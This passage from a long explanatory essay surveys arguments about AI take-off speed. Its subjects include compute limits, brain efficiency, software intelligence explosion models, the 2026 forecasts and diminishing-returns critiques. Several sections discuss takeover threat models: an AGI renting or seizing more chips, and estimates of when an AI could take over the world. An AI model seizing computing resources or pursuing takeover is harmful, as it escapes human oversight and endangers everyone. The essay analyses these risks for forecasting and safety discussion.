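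Developers have since reached the top of this range without building an AGI. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP for just the later stages of training its 2025 model Grok 4. Cannell could reply that he never treated compute as sufficient, and that GPT-4 had already matched the brain in calculations while making far fewer memory accesses. But another explanation is that current software uses its compute much less efficiently than the brain does. In that case, better software could get much more out of the same chips, a possibility his bound leaves out.

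### Renting or seizing more machines

No AGI is likely to get every chip in the world. Cannell estimated that only about a tenth of GPUs were available to rent, and that renting all the flagship ones would cost over $1 million an hour. With a tenth of the chips, all the times in the table become ten times longer. The chips would also have to train one model together while scattered around the world. If they could not do that efficiently, Cannell expected the useful compute to fall by another factor of 10 to 100.

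Stealing computing power would not help the first AGI much either, because it will probably start on one of the largest machines in existence. A program on Cannell's home computer could gain almost four orders of magnitude in computing power by moving to the world's largest supercomputer, but a program that already fills a giant cluster could not make a comparable gain. The operators of such clusters also watch them closely.

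Recent figures support him on this point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would have increased its compute at most tenfold. Anthropic's 2026 agreement to take over xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, an exceptionally large rental, covered only about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

New GPUs take months or years to arrive. Cannell also dismissed Yudkowsky's faster route, in which an AI builds molecular machinery, because he thinks living cells are already about as good as practical nanotechnology can get. A computer made from similar parts would resemble a million brains in vats and need years or decades to learn anything.

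### Why Cannell expects no sudden leap in software

Better software would loosen the bound as much as more chips would. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut every time in the table to a tenth, and a hundredfold gain would turn the high-compute case into the low-compute one. Cannell therefore needed a separate argument that no such gain will come suddenly.

He starts from trade-offs in engineering. In a young field, designers can often improve one quality without making another worse. Later they run out of such improvements. Larger wings, for instance, give an aircraft more lift but also more drag. A design has reached the *Pareto frontier* when any further improvement in one quality makes another worse.

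Video games suggest that programmers can reach this frontier quickly. Each new generation of hardware allowed new kinds of games, and programmers did not take decades to find out what the machines could do. Even the cleverest programmer could not get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600. If AI software catches up with hardware as quickly, a large hardware overhang will not have time to build up, which would also support Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case.

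Cannell thinks the search for learning methods is similarly far along. Evolution explored brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in separate lineages. AI researchers then rediscovered the main idea with neural networks. A method many orders of magnitude better would have to be very different and very hard to find.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answers that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. He adds that Go is simple enough for a small network to master, so most of a brain's capacity is wasted on it. A commenter objects that AI has also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated game. Cannell replies that one cheap processor core can simulate all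 of Dota 2 as well, and suggests driving as a better test.

Cannell's argument is weakest in a footnote, where he says he has found room for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement. He thinks developers will need most of it just to reach a powerful AGI. But if even two orders of magnitude were left over, an AGI that found those improvements could train a hundred times faster on the same chips.

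### How efficient is the brain?

Cannell's view also rests on the claim that the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficient computation. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, which should leave a great deal of room for better machines. *Brain Efficiency*, an earlier essay by Cannell, explains how this affects take-off. If the brain is a million times worse than the practical limit, hardware can improve about a millionfold after it first matches the brain. That would normally take perhaps two decades, but an intelligence explosion could make it happen much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, hardware that matches it has little room left to improve, and the take-off will be slower.

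The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information must release at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat at room temperature. Cannell argues that a reliable computer needs closer to one electronvolt per bit. By his figures, the brain uses about 10 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, or roughly 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A machine a million times more efficient would use less than one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for even one reliable bit.

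In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the blogger DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's estimate that a synapse needs at least 6,000 electronvolts to do the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DaemonicSigil calculated that thermodynamics would let a digital circuit do it with 0.32 electronvolts, and argued that moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy in every bit they erase, and agreed that he should have made this clearer. He doubts that "reversible" computers, which would recover that energy, will be practical in the foreseeable future.

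Critics also challenged the narrower claim. In 2023 a contest to check Cannell's physics drew more than a hundred comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results, includes a calculation that a real coaxial cable could carry data using nearly 200 times less energy per millimetre than the minimum Cannell had given for such wires. Byrnes, one of the four winners, rejected Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiny tiles that each copy a bit to the next, because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once. The organiser, who had previously given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them.

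Physicists outside the dispute also differ in emphasis. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain to save energy, because it uses so much of the body's supply. He also reports that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter. These views are compatible, because the brain could be far from the physical limit and still be hard to beat with any machine that people know how to build.

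In any case, efficiency matters less for an AGI than for an animal. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of Cannell's essays, pointed out that a brain has to fit inside a skull and live on food, while a company can build a computer the size of a factory and connect it to a power station. The physics dispute doesn't affect his bound on retraining, which depends on the number of chips and the length of training runs, but the claim that hardware has little room left to improve is much weaker.

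### How long would the shortage last?

Even if the first AGI needs the largest machine available, a large hardware overhang may already exist, because a later version with better software might need much less. In chess, for example, hippke found in *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish, a much later program, plays at Deep Blue's level on a PC processor from 1994. Ordinary computers were therefore powerful enough three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but nobody had yet written the program.

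Human programmers took many years to use up that overhang, and AGIs might be much faster. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that an AI needing so much hardware has a lot to gain from better algorithms, and they add that it could also gain from better chip designs. As evidence of the possible gain, they note that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that intelligence can run on far less energy, but not how quickly an AI could reach that efficiency or how much of the gain would require new chips.

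How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast software and hardware improve. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, says that better algorithms and cheaper chips have cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 about fourfold a year. If the cost of running an AGI fell as fast, the same budget would run about a thousand times as many copies after five years. A commenter on Cannell's essay expected AI researchers to improve software about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months, which would let the hardware that ran one copy run about a hundred within a year.

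Cannell would not find a take-off of that kind absurd. He was arguing against a take-off in hours or days, and he agreed with much of another commenter's description of AI researchers speeding up their own development. He expects smooth but accelerating growth, leading to a singularity in about 2047. So even if he is right that the first AGI will not take off within a week, it could still bring enormous changes within a year.

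### Small differences in brains, large differences in achievement

Cannell's bound limits compute, but capability might rise much faster than compute. He describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with about ten times the training compute, roughly threefold from its larger size and threefold from a longer childhood, plus some small changes in design. A factor of ten is one level in his table. If one level accounts for the gap in capability between other primates and humans, gaining two more in a week could be decisive.

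Cannell answers that the difference came from language, a threshold he thinks can be crossed only once. Some commenters doubted this. One pointed out that people share only what they can put into words, so much of a great scientist's skill dies with the scientist, whereas an AI could copy its whole mind. Another noted that people had fire, stone tools and probably language for a very long time before farming. Farming and industry then changed the world without any comparable change in the brain. Cannell agreed that a lot of knowledge dies with people, but thought books and computers already preserve much of the most important knowledge.

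Another commenter raised the case of Einstein, who did far more for science than an average person despite having no more FLOP. Cannell replied that talent seems to level off at the top. He sees no sign that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived was ten times as capable as von Neumann. This is some evidence about how capable the human design can get, but an AGI could change its design in ways that human genes never have.

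These objections mean that a limit on compute cannot by itself guarantee a gentle take-off, though they do not show that one more level would matter as much as the last one did for primates.

### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Cannell's own figures also allow a very large number of copies. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that one GPU from 2021 can do enough calculations to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A developer would need about 1,000 GPUs to run the first copy, and the same GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies at once. On this estimate, a developer with 100,000 GPUs would have the equivalent of 100,000 new researchers on the first day, even though training the AGI might have taken all of those GPUs. In Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, by contrast, the developer has only a single AGI.

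Ord gives a more recent reason to expect few copies. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly through long reasoning, which takes more compute per answer. Dario Amodei estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a leading model could later run "millions" of copies of it. If the first AGI needs 100 times as much compute per answer, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The first human-level AI might even cost more than the people it could replace, in which case its developer couldn't use profits from early copies to buy more chips.

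The multiplier could be much larger than 100. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. An increase of that size would cut the number of copies from a million to a hundred. It would also make possible the late but gradual take-off that Sandberg found hard to defend. If developers reach human level by spending more and more compute on each answer, the hardware one AGI needs rises along with the hardware available.

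But a high running cost may be temporary, because a developer can train a new model to immediately give the answers that the old one reached slowly. DeepMind did this with its 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The program's neural network proposed moves, and a search through thousands of possible continuations improved on them. DeepMind trained the network to predict the improved moves, ran the search again with the better network, and repeated the process.

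If this worked for research, developers would pay for the long reasoning once, during training, and could then run many cheap copies. The method is easiest to apply in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Where checking is slow or depends on judgement, the first AGIs could remain expensive, and therefore scarce, for longer.

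## The case for runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips

An AGI that needs a whole data centre to run could still cause a fast take-off if it can improve its software quickly enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. They assume that the stock of chips stops growing once AI can do all of AI research, and ask whether progress would then speed up or slow down. Real developers would keep buying chips, which makes runaway progress more likely than it would be under this assumption.

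### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. Once AI can do research, those copies can work on software, meaning everything in an AI system except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around the model. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further.

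If the first automated researchers need a lot of compute to run, as Ord warned, even ten million copies might do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this limitation to be short-lived, because software efficiency was already doubling about every six months with people doing the research. They guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

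Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much more work each doubling of efficiency takes than the last. In the simplest example, one AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

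### The meaning of r

Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here includes gains in capability as well as savings in compute. An improvement counts as one doubling if it raises the AIs' combined productivity as much as doubling their number would.

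Davidson and a co-author, Houlden, give the underlying equation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In its simplest form, it is:

rate of improvement = constant × research effort^λ × efficiency^(1 − β)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The returns *r* equal λ/β.

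When AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing effort with efficiency in the equation and dividing by efficiency gives the growth rate:

growth rate = constant × efficiency^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above one, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

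For example, suppose λ is one and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If β is 2, *r* is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

| Doubling | Time if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 48 months |
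| 5 | 1.5 months | 96 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. That takes about 17 months in the first case and more than 15 years in the second.

If *r* stays at 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 20 months, however many doublings there are, so the equation gives infinite efficiency by then, which no real process can reach. The 21st doubling would have to take about four hours, which leaves little time to train or test anything. There must also be a limit to what software can get out of a given computer, since no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall to zero. The equation must therefore stop being accurate before the 20 months are over, and the practical question is how much the software improves before it does.

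Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from better software and more chips combined. The thirtyfold improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research.

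With the number of chips fixed, they put *r* at roughly 0.5 to 2. Progress could run away or fail to within this range, so their argument shows only that runaway progress is plausible. They lowered the range because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, which a fixed stock of chips would not provide. They are less worried about the months it takes to train each new model, since a developer can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

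Their model also complicates Sandberg's forecast that an early take-off will be gradual. An early AGI would have less spare hardware, but if AI automates research early, people will have found fewer of the easy software improvements, so *r* is more likely to be above one.

### Simulating the take-off

Davidson and Houlden used this model to estimate how large a software intelligence explosion would be. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour. They then ran the simulation many times, drawing four uncertain inputs from these ranges:

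| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Extra speed from doubling the number of researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and the compute available for experiments stays the same. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic formula mostly suggested a speed-up of 10- to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure as their middle value because less capable AIs may already have found the easiest improvements. Their middle value for *r* starts from a measurement in image recognition, which they adjusted several times, largely by judgement.

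"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years in that time. A year of progress here means a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual pace, so three years is a thousandfold increase. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart.

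Most of the gain in a typical run comes from the jump in research labour at the start, so the 60% figure depends less on runaway progress than it may seem. An eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would bring eight years' worth of software progress. That would count as four years of overall progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. At the middle values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and *r* falls below one after the software has gone a sixth of the way to its limits. To fit ten years of overall progress into one, software would have to improve 20 times as fast as before on average over the year. That takes a much larger initial jump or an *r* that stays well above one, which is why the odds drop to 20%.

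The simulation leaves out new chips, which would speed progress up, and human decisions to pause for safety or legal checks, which would slow it down. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from about 20% to 32%. They say their overall conclusion still holds, but the higher chance is considerably more worrying.

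### How far software is from its limits

Davidson and Houlden are especially uncertain about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸. That AI would need 10,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same amount, so software could improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's efficiency. They widen this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

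They then argue that the brain is far from the limit, mainly because people don't live long enough to learn all that their brains could hold. They roughly count one piece of data per second, so the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses receive only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for every adjustable number in the network. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Because the rule may not apply, they put the gain at between 10 and 100,000 times.

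Davidson and Houlden add six smaller gains. For example, better teaching material might be worth a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from biological constraints such as slow signals might be worth a factor of 3 to 100. Copies of an AI could also exchange information directly instead of through language, which might be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Multiplying all seven factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure from 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives their range of 6 to 16.

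This method is almost bound to produce a large answer, because it assumes that each of the seven gains is worth at least a factor of three. Historical gains have also been much smaller. As Davidson and Houlden note, Epoch AI found that the training efficiency for matching GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains. If Cannell's "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude means three, software could deliver about three years of progress on fixed hardware before improvements ran out, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

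### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to predict when such a take-off will begin. Its model simulates AI research as AI takes over more of the work. An important milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group first estimated how much effective compute this would take using METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. But it was unclear what length would amount to full automation, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other uses AI companies' revenue.

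AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

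The largest change came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

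Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

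They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median one, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May. Simpler methods that extend recent trends mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of them extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated.

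The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on data from the same company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Lifland and colleagues warn that their update, which they published quickly, may contain errors, and they could not establish why their earlier model had been so wrong.

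In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that others have read too much into METR's findings. METR studied only AI research, so its results don't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every other field. That step might require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments.

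This second objection matters a great deal for Eth and Davidson's argument, which assumes a fixed number of chips. If extra experimental compute caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, progress would slow once the chip supply stopped growing. METR's findings are good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but they cannot show that *r* would be above one on fixed hardware.

Others also changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, after saying earlier in the year that it was probably most of a decade away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter,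 but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Dangerous AI before a chip boom

Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Byrnes's forecast, and Alex Mallen argue that AI could become dangerous on roughly the existing supply of chips even if software progress never runs away. They think there is a 75% chance that a developer could build an AI capable of taking over the world before using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend, and a 60% chance that a developer will do so. Both estimates assume that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040.

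Their probabilities are high because a software intelligence explosion is only one of several routes. A single jump in the speed of research might be enough, even if progress then slowed. Researchers might also find another large improvement like the reasoning models of 2024, or a developer might buy many more chips from existing factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, so its factories could have switched from other products to AI chips. AI companies have bought far more chips since then, so there is probably less capacity left to convert.

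The order of events matters because a chip boom would give the world time and warning. New factories take a long time to build, and a rush of construction would make it obvious that AI was transforming the economy. Developers would also depend more on their suppliers. For example, the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, and the Dutch government could demand a say in how AI develops. If no boom is needed, governments may have much less warning and less influence. Eth and Davidson add that rules based on compute would quickly become outdated, since better software would make the same number of chips far more powerful.

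The probabilities depend on what counts as being able to take over. Greenblatt and Mallen count an AI as able if it, perhaps working with people, would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding if nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter objected that existing AI might already qualify, because a company with no competitors could keep improving its AI until it was strong enough. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was a problem and suggested a stricter one, under which governments and companies could no longer prevent a takeover by acting within a few months.

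The commenter also doubted that software would outpace hardware, because chips, spending and algorithms have all grown together and past trends already reflect the fact that algorithms can improve faster than factories can expand. Greenblatt replied that human research labour had grown much more slowly than the other inputs, and estimated that it had grown about 1.6-fold a year, after adjusting for the inefficiency of larger teams, while hardware grew about fourfold and algorithms improved three- to fourfold. If human labour produced most of the improvement in algorithms, AI researchers whose numbers grow with every software gain could make progress much faster, but if the growing supply of hardware produced it, they would soon stall on a fixed number of chips. It is hard to tell from past trends alone which mattered more, because labour and hardware grew during the same years. Greenblatt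 put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at about 50%.

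## The case that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

AI progress may not keep accelerating even if AI takes over all AI research. The philosopher David Thorstad argues for this view in detail. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an ever faster rate until it was several orders of magnitude above the average person's. The forecast he doubts is much more ambitious than Forethought's, in which a few years' worth of AI progress might fit into one.

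Thorstad doesn't rule out such growth, but he thinks it would be so unusual that people should give it a low probability until there is strong evidence for it. He gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down: ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold back all the others, physical resources are finite, and capability rises more slowly than the inputs that produce it. These obstacles would prevent self-improvement from accelerating at all only if they grew faster than the AI's own contribution to research. Otherwise, they would only limit how far the acceleration goes.

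### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

His main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same growing difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

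But progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows even faster. In Eth and Davidson's model, progress slows down only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last. The chip industry was far below that threshold. Effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, each would have taken a little over half as long as the last. In Eth and Davidson's terms, *r* was about 5.

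So the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is compatible with runaway progress. But AI software may not do as well as chips did, and estimates for AI itself matter more. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He is more worried about a small increase in difficulty that compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

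### Slow steps and finite resources

A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If a new method makes nine hours of a ten-hour job instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In AI research, the slow step might be waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. For hardware, it might be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity.

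Under this argument, research can still speed up, but only to a limit set by the share of the work that can't be automated. If that share is half, research can become at most twice as fast, and if it is a hundredth, at most a hundred times as fast. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress at the human-only pace every year, which he considers dangerous.

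Physical limits also restrict the size of a take-off more than they rule one out. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware can keep improving at its past rate, but they matter much less for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new hardware.

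### Do more inputs make AI more intelligent?

Thorstad's fourth reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would accept that they have.

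Whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale. Researchers usually measure strength at chess in Elo points, and Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither description is more correct than the other.

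Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete, which has grown at least exponentially in recent years. But Ord warns against treating it as a measure of general intelligence. An AI that completed the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability could in principle have an infinite time horizon and still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity.

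How much additional research each gain makes possible matters more for self-improvement. Thorstad's argument could rule out acceleration altogether, because if doubling an AI's computing power or efficiency hardly improved its research, the loop would fizzle out however easy the doublings were. However, a developer can also use a doubling to run twice as many copies. Ord says models based on this idea describe a "labour explosion", since the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. Thorstad's evidence about intelligence does not count against such an explosion. The explosion could still fail if the extra copies got in each other's way or had no chips left for experiments.

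### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the thesis that skill at designing AI rises in proportion to intelligence with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design over ordinary people let him invent a computer while they invented nothing important.

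Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, cannot show what will happen after many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so skill at design depends on more than intelligence. The machines Turing designed also could not design anything themselves.

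These are good objections to the example, but the first also applies to forecasts of a slowdown. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may later rise or fall.

Bostrom gives more reasons than Chalmers. One is that an AI might improve rapidly by absorbing far more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. This is a little unfair, because no single person has read it all. But developers have since trained language models on far more text than anyone could read, which produced large gains without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever programming insight might be enough. Thorstad accepts the possibility but says Bostrom gives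 no evidence for it. Byrnes later tried to provide some with his argument from the human cortex.

The most important disagreement is about history. Bostrom supposes that AI systems doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The same effort would then have added twice as much capability after each doubling, so recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, would have halved each time. If recalcitrance kept falling this way after an AI began contributing effort in proportion to its own intelligence, its intelligence would grow faster than exponentially and, in the model, become infinite at a definite date.

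Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. The effort needed to *double* the number of transistors did increase, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one unit. By 2014, a doubling took 18 times as much work as in 1971 and added about two million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom's model still produces an explosion when the rise in effort is included.

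Thorstad's other objection is stronger. The number of transistors is not a measure of intelligence, and nobody has shown that AI became twice as intelligent every 18 months. Without such a measure, Bostrom's claim about the past is closer to an assumption than to evidence.

### Is designing a mind too hard to compute?

In two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and a follow-up, the writer Ramez Naam tried to show mathematically that self-improvement would fizzle out. He argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence, and compared this to many problems in chemistry.

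Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Call the makers' intelligence 1, and suppose this lets them handle a difficulty of 1. An AI with an intelligence of 2 can handle a difficulty of 2:

intelligence of the next AI = √2 ≈ 1.4

In Naam's example, an AI twice as intelligent as its original makers designs a new AI that is about 1.4 times as intelligent as those makers but only 70% as intelligent as its designer. Naam concluded that this is not "escape velocity" for self-improvement.

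The example doesn't quite work, because makers who could only handle a difficulty of 1 could not have designed the first AI. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could always copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent as itself. Naam's second post uses a better version, in which a mind with an intelligence of 1 can design one with an intelligence of 2. Under the same square rule, the next three generations have intelligences of about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach 4 without reaching it.

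This version does rule out runaway progress if each generation has the same resources as the last. But the ceiling depends heavily on the first step. If the makers could design a mind ten times as intelligent as themselves, the same rule would put the ceiling at 100 times their intelligence. An AI could therefore end up far above human level even if each improvement was proportionally smaller than the one before. Naam's calculation also leaves out the possibility of adding hardware. If later generations can keep adding enough of it, the ceiling disappears.

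Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, was more cautious than either side. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

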